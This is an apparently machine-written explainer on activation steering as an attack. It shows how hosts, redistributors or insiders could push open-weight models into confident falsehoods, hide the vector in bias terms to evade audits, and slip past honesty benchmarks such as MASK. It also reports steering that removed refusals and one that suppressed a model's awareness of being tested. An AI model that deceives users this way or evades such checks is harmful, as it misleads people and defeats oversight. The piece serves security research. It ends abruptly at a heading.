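# Activation steering as an attack: making open-weight language models state falsehoods with confidence

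## What activation steering is and who could use it to spread falsehoods

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while processing text. Someone steering a model adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to its internal state partway through the computation, without retraining the model or rewording the question. This shifts the output towards whatever the vector represents, such as a warmer tone or shorter answers. Researchers developed the technique to control models with little compute and to study how they work. It can also push a model towards confident falsehoods, meaning false statements made fluently and without expressed doubt.

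The concern centres on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. They are widely used, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone had more than three million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced such models, and that researchers say this is narrowing its AI capability gap with the United States.

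### Weights and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads every token's vector, computes something from it and adds the result back to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. Part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from other tokens; the rest works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

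A language model's weights are its trained parameters, which are stored in a file and stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from the weights and the input text, so they differ for every text and exist only while the model runs. The residual stream consists of activations.

An outsider's access to a model's activations depends on how the developer releases the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. For an open-weight model, the developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Anyone with these can run every layer on their own machine and read or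 overwrite any activation.

### The steering operation

Write h for the residual-stream vector at some layer. Steering replaces it:

h becomes h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, a number that sets how hard the vector pushes. A negative α pushes the other way. The usual way to compute v, given in its standard form in *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), is to take the average activation over a set of texts that show the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over a set that shows the unwanted one. Averaging cancels much of the variation within each set, and the subtraction leaves the difference between the sets. That difference can also include unrelated features, such as topic or length, so carelessly chosen texts give a vector with side effects. An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used one pair of prompts,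 for example one expressing love and one expressing hate.

A harmless example shows how adding a steering vector changes an answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and can reply only Canberra or Sydney, each as a single token. The model gives each reply a score. Canberra's score minus Sydney's is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of Canberra's probability divided by Sydney's. Log-odds of 2.2 mean that the odds of Canberra are about nine to one, a probability of 90%. If a steering vector lowers the log-odds by 4.4, they become −2.2, and Canberra's probability falls to 10%. The answer will read as smoothly as before, but a model set to write its most probable token will now answer Sydney every time. A model that instead draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities will still answer Canberra about once in ten tries.

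The margin moves by a fixed amount because the model scores each token by taking the inner product of the final vector h with that token's vector u. The margin is therefore (u_Canberra − u_Sydney)·h, and replacing h with h + αv changes it by α(u_Canberra − u_Sydney)·v, whatever h was. This means that an answer that starts out more probable takes a larger shift to overturn. If Canberra begins at 99%, the margin is 4.6, and after a shift of −4.4 Canberra still has 55%.

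This is a simplification, because people normally steer partway through the model's layers. Every later layer then computes from the altered vector, so the shift that reaches the output may differ in size or direction from the one originally applied. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) states more generally that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the model's state where it is applied and on the computation that follows.

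Over a limited range, the constant shift is a good approximation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would make statements typical of, for example, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The researchers varied the strength of the steering and the number of example answers in the prompt. A formula in which steering adds a constant to the log-odds predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98. The formula failed when the steering was too strong, and in some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Because the questions were about personality, the formula may not fit factual questions as well, and the numbers in the Canberra example above are only illustrative.

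In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested stronger steering. They found that as steering strength rises, the log-odds of the wanted answer first climb almost linearly, then bend, then flatten. They also tracked how likely the model was to produce any coherent, on-topic answer, wanted or not. That likelihood was highest with little or no steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. They attribute this decline to large shifts moving the activations outside the region familiar from training, where the remaining layers can no longer decode them reliably. An attacker who needs the model to seem normal must therefore steer strongly enough to displace the true answer, but not so strongly that the model produces obvious nonsense.

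Both studies used models from 2024, so their figures are dated, but newer models also respond to steering. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), a related form of steering cut the rate at which Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, refused harmful requests from 99% to 12%. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) cites a report in which Anthropic steered its own Claude 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. The rate of unsafe behaviour, close to zero in the standard tests, rose, to 8% in one trial. Neither result concerns truthfulness, but both show that steering still works on models newer than those behind the theory.

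### In the running code or in the saved file

The formula looks like something a person must do while the model runs. It need not be. When a layer writes to the residual stream, its last step commonly has the form Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights, z is the layer's intermediate result and b is the bias term, a fixed list of numbers that the layer adds every time. Steering adds αv on top. But αv is also a fixed list of numbers, so

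Wz + b + αv = Wz + (b + αv)

and a model whose saved bias term is b + αv behaves exactly like the original model with steering switched on. Xu and colleagues use this identity to place steering in one family with fine-tuning, as a change to a small share of a model's parameters.

The equivalence has been used in practice for years. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered LLaMA models towards truthful answers and showed that the whole intervention amounted to adding one constant vector per layer. They also published a Llama 2 model with those constants written into its bias terms, so anyone who downloaded it got a steered model that needed no steering code. The algebra still holds, although the models are long out of date.

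Storing the steering vector in a bias term works only under two conditions. First, the vector and its strength must stay fixed, because a bias term adds the same values every time. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Out, Bias In*, studied biased answers with a program that monitors the model's probabilities and adjusts the strength as it goes. A program like that has to be part of the code that runs the model. Second, the layer must have a bias term. If the designers left it out, someone has to add one, which changes the model's structure as well as its parameters. MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems lists adding layers and processing steps as a separate technique, *Modify AI Model Architecture*.

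A model's bias terms can store a constant offset, but its weight matrices cannot, because they multiply activations and so cannot produce a constant. Glass and colleagues' statement that such an offset "cannot be absorbed into weights" is therefore true only of the matrices. They instead edit the matrices to remove a direction. If d is a vector of length one, the edited matrix W − ddᵀW produces no output along d. They also used a version that amplifies the direction, which can strengthen a feature already present in the activations but, unlike an added vector, cannot introduce one that is absent.

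How the alteration can be detected depends on where it is. If it is in the saved weights, comparing the file with the one the developer published will reveal it. If it is in the running code, the weights file is identical to the original. Hashmi and colleagues stress this second case, in which the user's prompt is also unchanged, so an audit of either would not detect the alteration. A user who sees only the answers cannot tell the two cases apart, because a constant vector produces the same answers in both.

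### Three aims

"Making a model lie" can mean at least three different changes, and an attacker who achieves one has not necessarily achieved the others. Bigelow and colleagues list truthfulness and uncertainty as separate targets that researchers have steered, each with its own direction in the activations. MITRE's *Poison AI Model*, from the same catalogue, also distinguishes altering a model on chosen topics, concepts or facts from degrading its performance in general.

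Lowering truthfulness in general makes the model give more wrong answers on all subjects. It might get Australia's capital, a boiling point and the date of a treaty wrong, with no pattern that serves anyone in particular. The operation h + αv suits this aim because it adds the same αv whatever the text is about. The drawback for the attacker is that somebody will check some of the errors, since they occur on every subject.

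To plant one chosen false answer, an attacker needs the model to say Sydney when asked for Australia's capital but still say Ottawa when asked for Canada's. A constant vector is poorly suited to this because it is applied whatever the question. A push from Canberra towards Sydney would also affect answers about where the Australian parliament sits, which the attacker may welcome, and about the population of Canberra, which may become muddled. Knowledge editing, which changes a model's answer about one chosen fact, usually by editing its weights, suits this aim better.

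Verbal uncertainty is the doubt a model puts into words, as in "I believe it is Canberra, but please check." Reducing it changes the wording of an answer but not the content, so the model just says "Canberra", which is still true. This change alone need not create any new falsehoods, but it removes the warning that used to come with the answers most likely to be wrong, which turns some of the model's ordinary mistakes into confident falsehoods. It would do more damage combined with either of the other two changes, because readers are more likely to check a planted error if it is hedged.

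All three differ from ordinary error, which nobody intends. Unaltered models also state falsehoods, sometimes because the training data was wrong or thin, and sometimes because of what Li and colleagues describe as a gap between "knowing" and "telling", in which the activations carry the right answer but the text gives a wrong one. A false answer is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and so is a mismatch between a model's activations and its text. In an attack, someone has deliberately made the model differ from the original, so that it makes more errors, different errors, or the same errors with fewer hedges.

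Steering a model towards falsehood also differs from removing its refusals, the best-known hostile use of steering. Glass and colleagues cut the average refusal rate of five models on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Such a model is dangerous because its accurate answers can help its user harm other people. The user is normally the person who removed the refusals, so nobody is deceived. A model steered towards falsehood can still refuse every harmful request it refused before, such as one for bomb-making instructions, so a tester who checks only for refusals would pass it.

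### Who could do it

The US standards agency NIST (2025) would call this kind of attack an integrity violation, which is deliberate interference that makes a system perform poorly against its intended objectives and produce outputs that match the attacker's. NIST wrote the definition for predictive systems, but it also fits language models. The same document sorts attackers by what they control. Its categories include model control (power over the parameters), source code control (power over the software, including third-party libraries) and query access (only the ability to send inputs and receive outputs). Steering requires model control or source code control, and different people get this control in different ways.

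A dishonest host has both. The host runs a model and serves its answers to users, and it controls the weights, the serving software, any hidden instructions placed before the user's question, and the text sent to users. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that the host's customers cannot check for themselves that it ran the model as agreed, and have no evidence tying an answer to the computation that should have produced it. They focus mainly on proprietary models, but note that businesses increasingly pay cloud companies to run open models too, because the models have grown too large to run comfortably in-house. A customer may therefore know which open-weight model the host advertises, and even have a copy of it, but still have no proof that this model produced the answer without steering. Steering is one of several options for such a host, which could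 also rewrite the answers directly.

Someone who redistributes an altered copy controls much less. This attacker downloads an open-weight model, changes it and uploads the result, perhaps as a smaller or specially tuned version. Other people then run it with their own software and prompts. Unless the attacker can persuade them to run extra code too, the steering has to be in the saved file, which is possible only because of the bias-term equivalence. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions, which makes it easier for a single participant to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to establish afterwards who did it. If an open model misbehaves, nobody can reliably recall its copies the way a developer can withdraw a closed model.

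The redistributor also cannot control whether the next person trains the file further, which they may well do. Glass and colleagues tested how further training affects steering stored in the weights, using refusals and brevity as their targets. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals, the models' average refusal rate rose from 6% back to 61%. After training in which a reward model scored the answers, it was only 7%. Both kinds of training reversed less than 1% of the edit itself, so the refusals that returned after ordinary fine-tuning did so by working around the edit. The study did not test truthfulness, so it is unknown whether a model steered towards falsehood would recover in the same way. If it did, the file would still show signs of tampering after the behaviour had faded.

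The last kind of attacker is an intruder or insider at an honest host, which makes the company serving the model a victim along with its users. *Model Manipulation*, a short threat description from RAND, lists the ways in: compromised components from suppliers, staff with access to development or deployment systems, stolen credentials, and tampered build or packaging steps. It rates the difficulty as moderate and the consequences as high. Hashmi and colleagues study a version in which the attacker has little access. One compromised component of the serving software can read activations, add limited offsets to them and see the probabilities of the candidate answers, but it cannot inspect the weights or train anything. In their study of diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly filling in masked text, this access was enough to bias the answers. Open weights help this kind of intruder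 even without access to the host's copy, because the intruder can study the same model in private beforehand.

### Why an ordinary user of a closed service cannot

A person who types questions into a closed chatbot has only query access. They can send text but cannot add αv to the model's activations.

Mishra and colleagues proved that a text prompt almost certainly cannot reproduce the exact internal states that steering creates. A model accepts prompts up to some maximum length, built from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and each prompt produces one particular set of activations. The states that prompts can reach are therefore isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector produces a state outside that set with probability one. The proof covers random vectors and vectors made by subtracting averages. It also covers a vector built specially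 to match a reachable state at one token, because the steered computation then departs from the reachable states at the next token. The proof assumes that the model's internal functions are smooth in a technical sense, which holds for common choices. Searches for matching prompts on three open-weight models found none, as the theorem predicts.

The result concerns internal states and guarantees less about behaviour. A user can tell a chatbot to claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, and it may well comply. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, examples in the prompt and steering both add to the same log-odds, so enough of one can replace the other. Ordinary users are harmless in this respect because their prompts change only their own conversations, whereas a host, a redistributor or an intruder changes the answers that other people receive.

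Closed services have offered no steering, with one partial exception. Anthropic gave selected developers access to a trial interface for strengthening individual concepts inside Claude, The Decoder reported. The interface exposed only some of the model's internal features. Anthropic did not intend it for production use and kept the right to change it or shut it down at any time.

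## How models represent truth and confidence

Steering can push a model towards falsehood only if some direction in its activations affects whether its statements are true. To find one, researchers run the model on statements whose truth they know, record the activations and fit a linear probe, a classifier that takes the inner product of the activation vector with a fixed vector θ and labels the statement true if the result is above a threshold. If θ also separates true statements from false ones on subjects that the researchers did not use to fit it, it is a candidate truth direction. This shows only a correlation, so they must also move the activations along θ to test whether it affects what the model writes.

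### The first truth directions

Three studies from 2023 ran both kinds of test, on models that are now long out of date. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used short, uncontroversial statements that a city is in a certain country, that a Spanish word has a certain meaning, or that one number is larger than another. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models tested, true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters. Probes also carried over between subjects, and those fitted to number comparisons labelled the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy.

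True sentences are usually more probable than false ones, so the probes might have been detecting probability rather than truth. Negated statements help distinguish the two. The largest model rated France the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", although France makes the sentence false. Across the negated statements about translations, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89. A probe trained only to distinguish probable text from improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets with this kind of negative correlation. Marks and Tegmark therefore concluded that the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

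In the causal test, each model read two labelled examples and then had to label a third statement, about a Spanish word, TRUE or FALSE, while the researchers shifted its activations along a direction derived from statements about cities. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it labelled false ones. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.97 and the 70-billion one 0.95. For the reverse shift, which made the models label false statements TRUE, the scores were 0.85 and 0.81.

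These effects are large, but the model was only labelling statements, and labels are easier to disturb than answers it generates itself. A direction derived from probable and improbable text with no facts in it also scored 0.54 from true to false in the smaller model, and Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain why. They also found that a direction can classify statements well without steering the model well. Directions from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe, sorted the Spanish statements about as well as simple differences between averages, but the one derived from the same city statements scored only 0.52 when used for steering.

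Li and colleagues tested answers that the model wrote itself. They used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and fitted a separate probe to each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. The best probe distinguished true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time, against 50% by chance. Steering Alpaca, a model built on LLaMA, raised its share of truthful answers from 32.7% to 66.6%. The better-known figures of 32.5% and 65.1% come from a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so that a model cannot do well by answering "I have no comment" every time. In LLaMA-7B, steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers raised truthful answers from 31.6% to 45.1%, while steering in a random direction raised them only to 32.3%.

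*Representation Engineering* (2023) reports experiments on the same benchmark with LLaMA-2 chat models. The answer that the 70-billion-parameter model rated most probable was right 29.9% of the time. Choosing answers by a truthfulness direction in the same model's activations raised accuracy to between 66% and 70%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. Adding a fixed honesty vector raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 35.9% to 42.4%, and a vector recomputed for each input raised it to 54.0%. The researchers also subtracted the honesty vector, as an attacker would. A model that had correctly named Mount Everest then wrote that the world's highest mountain was in the United States. They showed this by example and gave no success rate.

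### New subjects and new wordings

How many subjects an attacker can affect with one steering vector depends partly on how general the model's truth directions are. A fully general direction might let one vector damage answers on every subject, while a vector from a narrow direction would damage answers only on subjects like those it came from.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give a reason to expect a model's representation of truth to generalise somewhat across subjects. True statements tend to appear in texts with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. A model can therefore predict the next part of a text better, whatever the subject, if it tracks whether the text has been true so far. A one-layer transformer they built to study this first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate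 true from false along a line, which then lowered its prediction error. They found supporting evidence in pretrained language models, but this is one possible way such representations form, and there may be others.

Negation gives the clearest evidence that a truth probe can work on some kinds of statements and fail on others. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. In some early layers, probes that were almost perfect on plain statements scored about 0 on the same statements with "not" added. By the middle layers, probes worked on both.

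Marks and Tegmark suggested how a truth probe could come to label negated statements backwards. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, even in the false statement "Paris is not in France". A probe that detects association instead of truth will classify plain statements correctly but get every negated one wrong. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. Marks and Tegmark's 2023 results fit that idea, since probes generalized better in larger models.

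The broadest recent test comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected statements of five kinds: true by definition, true of the world, true by logic, true within a fiction, and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, a probe fitted to any one kind worked well on the other four. The same probes were close to guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two sets of lies:

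- **Sycophantic lies.** The researchers asked a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and gave a preferred answer. They kept cases in which the model dropped its original answer to agree.
- **Lies by expectation.** They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement then breaks the user's expectation, and they counted it as the lie.

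A probe fitted to all the sets together did well on all of them, so a general direction does exist in this model even though probes fitted to narrow data miss it. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and subject-specific truth directions coexist. They could also predict which probes would carry over. The usual measure of similarity between two directions, the cosine of the angle between them, treats every dimension alike, but the activations in this study varied mainly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Weighting by Σ, the covariance of the test data, gives

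similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

and this explained 98% of the variation in how well probes carried over, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. Two directions can therefore look quite different and still sort real statements in almost the same way.

Their most important result for steering is that moving activations along subject-specific directions made the model favour correct answers more strongly, while moving them along the general direction slightly worsened its performance, even though the general direction detected truth well. If the same holds when steering away from the truth, an attacker would do better with a vector made for one subject than with one meant to cover everything. Older evidence gives less support for needing subject-specific vectors. Li and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA directions unchanged to three other question sets, and LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose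 on all of them, by between 1.5 and 4.7 percentage points.

### What a model represents and what it asserts

A probe may classify one answer as true while the model writes another. This mismatch can affect both truthfulness and honesty. *Representation Engineering* defines truthfulness as avoiding false statements and honesty as asserting what the model represents as true, even if that is mistaken. An ordinary accuracy test cannot distinguish dishonesty from ignorance, because both produce wrong answers.

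MASK is a benchmark that measures honesty separately, without looking at activations. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, which leaves open whether models believe things as people do. Each of the 1,500 test items concerns one checkable proposition, for instance the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test has three steps:

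1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, such as a request to write a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass. Its reply supplies the statement S.
2. The model answers neutral questions about the same fact three times, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. Consistent answers supply the belief B.
3. A second language model converts the replies into values for the proposition. A program then compares S with B to score honesty, and B with the true value T to score accuracy.

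A model lies if its statement under pressure (S) differs from its belief (B), as measured by neutral questions. It is inaccurate if B differs from the truth (T). Suppose the correct figure is 11.4%, but the model answers 4% to the neutral questions. If it also writes 4% under pressure, it is honest but wrong. If it writes 11.4%, it counts as lying even though the statement is true. Evasive replies and inconsistent beliefs do not count as lies.

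Across 27 models, larger ones were more accurate but no more honest. Training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Lying rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, but newer models have since replaced these, so the rates are no guide to current ones. The scoring agreed with human labels in 86% of a sample of 150 cases. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its replies matched the benchmark's label 84% of the time.

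Steering can also change the gap between what a model believes and what it states. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards honesty and raised its MASK score from 20.8 to 38.0.

A model steered towards falsehood might still do well on MASK's honesty score. A vector that acts on every prompt also acts on the neutral questions used to measure the model's beliefs, so the same false answer could appear as both statement and belief. The benchmark would then classify the model as honest but mistaken, and its lower accuracy score would look like ignorance. Ren and colleagues did not test models steered towards falsehood, so this is an inference from how the benchmark works.

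### A direction for expressed doubt

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu et al., 2025) studies the difference between how sure a model sounds and how consistent its answers are.

Verbal uncertainty, the doubt that a model expresses in its wording, depends on what a listener would conclude. If a speaker makes an utterance U about a proposition P in a context C, then

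verbal uncertainty = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

where Pr(P | U, C) is the probability that a listener would give to P after hearing U. Asked for England's 29th-largest city, a model might reply "Bournemouth" or "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". The second reply leaves the listener less convinced, so it has the higher verbal uncertainty. In practice, Ji and colleagues had another language model score several answers to each question and took the average.

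Semantic uncertainty is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when someone asks the same question repeatedly. To measure it, Ji and colleagues sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning and computed the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If every answer to a question about Australia's capital means Canberra, however the model phrases it, the entropy is 0. If half mean Canberra and half Sydney, it is 0.69. The measure takes no account of whether the answers are right.

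Ji and colleagues looked for verbal uncertainty, the doubt a model expresses in words, in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three sets of factual questions. To find its direction, they averaged the activations for questions that the model answered with much doubt and subtracted the average for questions it answered with little. The activations for the two groups formed separate clusters from the middle layers onwards. Adding the direction to the activations made all three models express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. Larger shifts had larger effects, although the effect on Qwen was much smaller, which the researchers attribute to its larger activations. The direction from one question set also worked on the other two. Because a language model had both selected the examples and scored the outcome, the researchers checked the result using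 a second method of finding the direction.

The two kinds of uncertainty did not match well. Their correlation averaged about 0.3 in the three smaller models and was 0.60 in Llama-3.1-70B. Part of the mismatch is harmless. A model that always replies "I don't know" expresses great doubt but has a semantic entropy near 0, because all its answers mean the same thing. This probably helps explain the lowest correlation, 0.05, since Llama-3.1-8B refused 43% of the questions in that set. The mismatch is harmful when the answers vary in meaning but each one sounds sure. Many of those answers were hallucinations, meaning in this study that they did not match the reference answer.

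This mismatch helps detect hallucinations. A classifier that used both verbal and semantic uncertainty beat one that used semantic uncertainty alone in all nine combinations of model and question set. The gain ranged from half a point of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) to 22 points. In the case with the largest gain, verbal uncertainty alone did just as well. Probes could also estimate both uncertainties from the question, before the model wrote anything. For Llama-3.1-8B, using these estimates lowered AUROC by one to nine points.

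Finally, Ji and colleagues used the direction to make models express more doubt in answers the detector flagged, in proportion to how far semantic uncertainty exceeded verbal uncertainty. Confident hallucinations, meaning wrong answers with little expressed doubt, fell by an average of 29.6% relative to their earlier rate. The table gives averages over the three question sets.

| Model | Correlation of the two uncertainties before steering | Confident hallucinations, before and after | Refusals, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
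|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 32.4%, 22.3% | 19.1%, 27.9% | 48.5%, 46.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 46.9%, 29.1% | 7.8%, 21.2% | 45.3%, 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 48.1%, 34.6% | 16.2%, 22.1% | 35.7%, 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.60 | 29.7%, 23.5% | 6.1%, 10.1% | 64.1%, 62.9% |

Much of the improvement came from refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, confident hallucinations fell by 10.1 percentage points, but only 3.4 points of that were wrong answers that now came with a hedge. In the rest, the model stopped giving a wrong answer, usually by declining to answer. Random vectors also reduced confident hallucinations, from 40.2% to 35.2% on one question set, while the doubt direction cut them to 26.2%. The doubt direction therefore has an effect of its own, but part of the reduction comes simply from disturbing the model.

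### Where overconfidence comes from

Those four models date from 2024, and the answers were only a sentence or so long. Two studies from 2026 examine the mechanism more closely, one of them in a newer model.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions and had each model rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 99. They traced the high ratings given to wrong answers back to a circuit, a set of connected components containing less than 0.6% of the model's internal connections. Keeping only those connections preserved more than 85% of the confidence signal, and cutting them removed 74% to 79% of it.

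To find what the circuit responds to, the researchers changed the answer that the model was rating. For example, Qwen answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. They replaced this in the transcript with the correct answer, "politician", then with a plausible wrong answer, "priest", and then with an irrelevant phrase, "board game". They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured high ratings over low ones. Over many such questions, confidence was lower for all three kinds of substitute than for the model's own answer, falling by 8.5 with the correct answer, 7.7 with the plausible wrong one and 8.7 with the irrelevant phrase.

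The circuit that retrieves facts is largely separate from the one for confidence. Only about three of its ten most important components were also among the top ten for confidence.

The substitution test covered one model and one question set. What it can show is also limited because Zhao and colleagues built the circuit from cases in which inserting the right answer sharply lowered confidence. In other cases the right answer raised confidence, and none of the components responsible were among the first circuit's top ten. These models are therefore somewhat sensitive to correctness, but the part that produces most of their overconfidence is largely insensitive to it.

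*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, on short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one. If asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should reply that it might be. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a confidence score from 1 to 5. How sure a model seems therefore depends heavily on how it is asked to answer.

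The researchers used transcoders, which break a layer's computation into many separate features, to find a small group of features that produced words such as "might". Suppressing this group reduced correct hedging from 99% to 0%, and "it might be in the blue box" became an assertion that it was. Suppressing the features most specific to certainty, or random features, changed nothing. Strengthening the doubt features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers in words, but only 1 of 241 overconfident scores. This agrees with Ji and colleagues' finding that expressed doubt has its own representation, and adds that a model sounds certain unless its doubt features are active. The evidence comes from one small model and artificial stories.

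### False without becoming hesitant

If the content of an answer and the doubt expressed about it are partly separate, steering could make the answer false without making it hesitant. The 2026 studies suggest that an attacker might not need to remove the doubt, because once the model has committed to Sydney as Australia's capital, the circuit for stated confidence would process Sydney much as it would have processed Canberra. If the answer were still hedged, subtracting the doubt direction could remove the hedge.

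Semantic uncertainty may not reveal the change either. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that steering lowers the probability of Canberra from 90% to 10% and raises that of Sydney from 10% to 90%. The semantic entropy is 0.33 in both cases, because it depends only on how probability is split between the answers. Weaker steering that made the two cities equally likely would raise the entropy to 0.69, and a user who asked several times would get conflicting answers, so a partly successful attack is easier to notice by this measure than a fully successful one.

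Researchers have tested the parts of this argument separately. Marks and Tegmark made models label true statements as false, and Ji and colleagues made models sound more sure or less sure. Zhao and colleagues showed that a model's confidence can follow the answer it has committed to. None of these studies made a model's own answers false and removed its doubt in the same experiment, so the combined effect is an inference from their results.

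Steering could fail to produce confident falsehoods in several ways. Zhao and colleagues changed the text of an answer, but steering changes a model's activations, and the confidence circuit may react differently to that. If a model's truth and doubt directions overlap, pushing an answer towards falsehood could also make the model more hesitant. The correlation of 0.60 in Llama-3.1-70B, about twice that in the smaller models, suggests that content and doubt may be more closely tied in larger models. Step-by-step reasoning could also interfere, because it gives a model more chances to bring up the right answer or express doubt about the wrong one. Mazzaccara and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with this reasoning switched off, and they cite earlier work in which it reduced overconfidence.

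## What steering attacks on truthfulness have achieved in tests

An early test of steering as an attack on truthfulness appeared in 2023. In *Trojan Activation Attack*, Wang and Shu (2024) steered two families of chat models, Llama 2 and Vicuna 1.5, away from several qualities their developers had trained into them, including truthfulness. Those models are long out of date, and the results are only of historical interest. The scoring still matters because it can make an evasive model look like one that states falsehoods.

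### An early attack on Llama 2 and Vicuna

Wang and Shu used the same 817 TruthfulQA questions as Li and colleagues. Two classifiers built on GPT-3 judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative, and the main score was the percentage of answers that were both. The attack lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on free-form questions from 65.5% to 55.3%. Across both models, and across both free-form prompts and prompts that offered a choice of two answers, the score fell by an average of 10.7 points. The 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 lost about as much as the 7B version.

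This score falls when answers become false, but it also falls when they become empty, since "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. An attacker who wants confident falsehoods needs answers that are informative and false, and simple subtraction gives their share:

informative but false = informative − (true and informative)

The last column of the table applies this to the published figures. Each cell gives the percentage before and after the attack.

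| Model and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative | Informative but false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, free-form | 89.8, 82.6 | 73.9, 69.9 | 65.5, 55.3 | 8.4, 14.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, choice | 91.8, 79.3 | 72.1, 71.5 | 65.1, 54.1 | 7.0, 17.4 |
| Vicuna-7B, free-form | 79.6, 66.6 | 46.6, 41.6 | 29.4, 25.2 | 17.3, 16.4 |
| Vicuna-7B, choice | 64.6, 99.3 | 55.2, 8.0 | 25.2, 7.8 | 30.0, 0.1 |

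In Llama 2, the attack increased informative falsehoods by 6 points with free-form prompts and by 10 with choice prompts. In Vicuna, it did not increase them with either type of prompt. With choice prompts, they fell from 245 answers to one while the share of true answers rose to 99.3%, because the steered model had mostly stopped giving informative answers. Yet the main score fell most in this setting, by 17.4 points, and Wang and Shu present this result as evidence that the attack works better on Vicuna than on Llama 2. The average fall of 10.7 points therefore overstates how much the attack increased falsehoods.

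Truthfulness was also harder to shift than some other targets. The same attack cut the models' refusal rate on toxic prompts by an average of 59 points.

### Planting a chosen wrong answer

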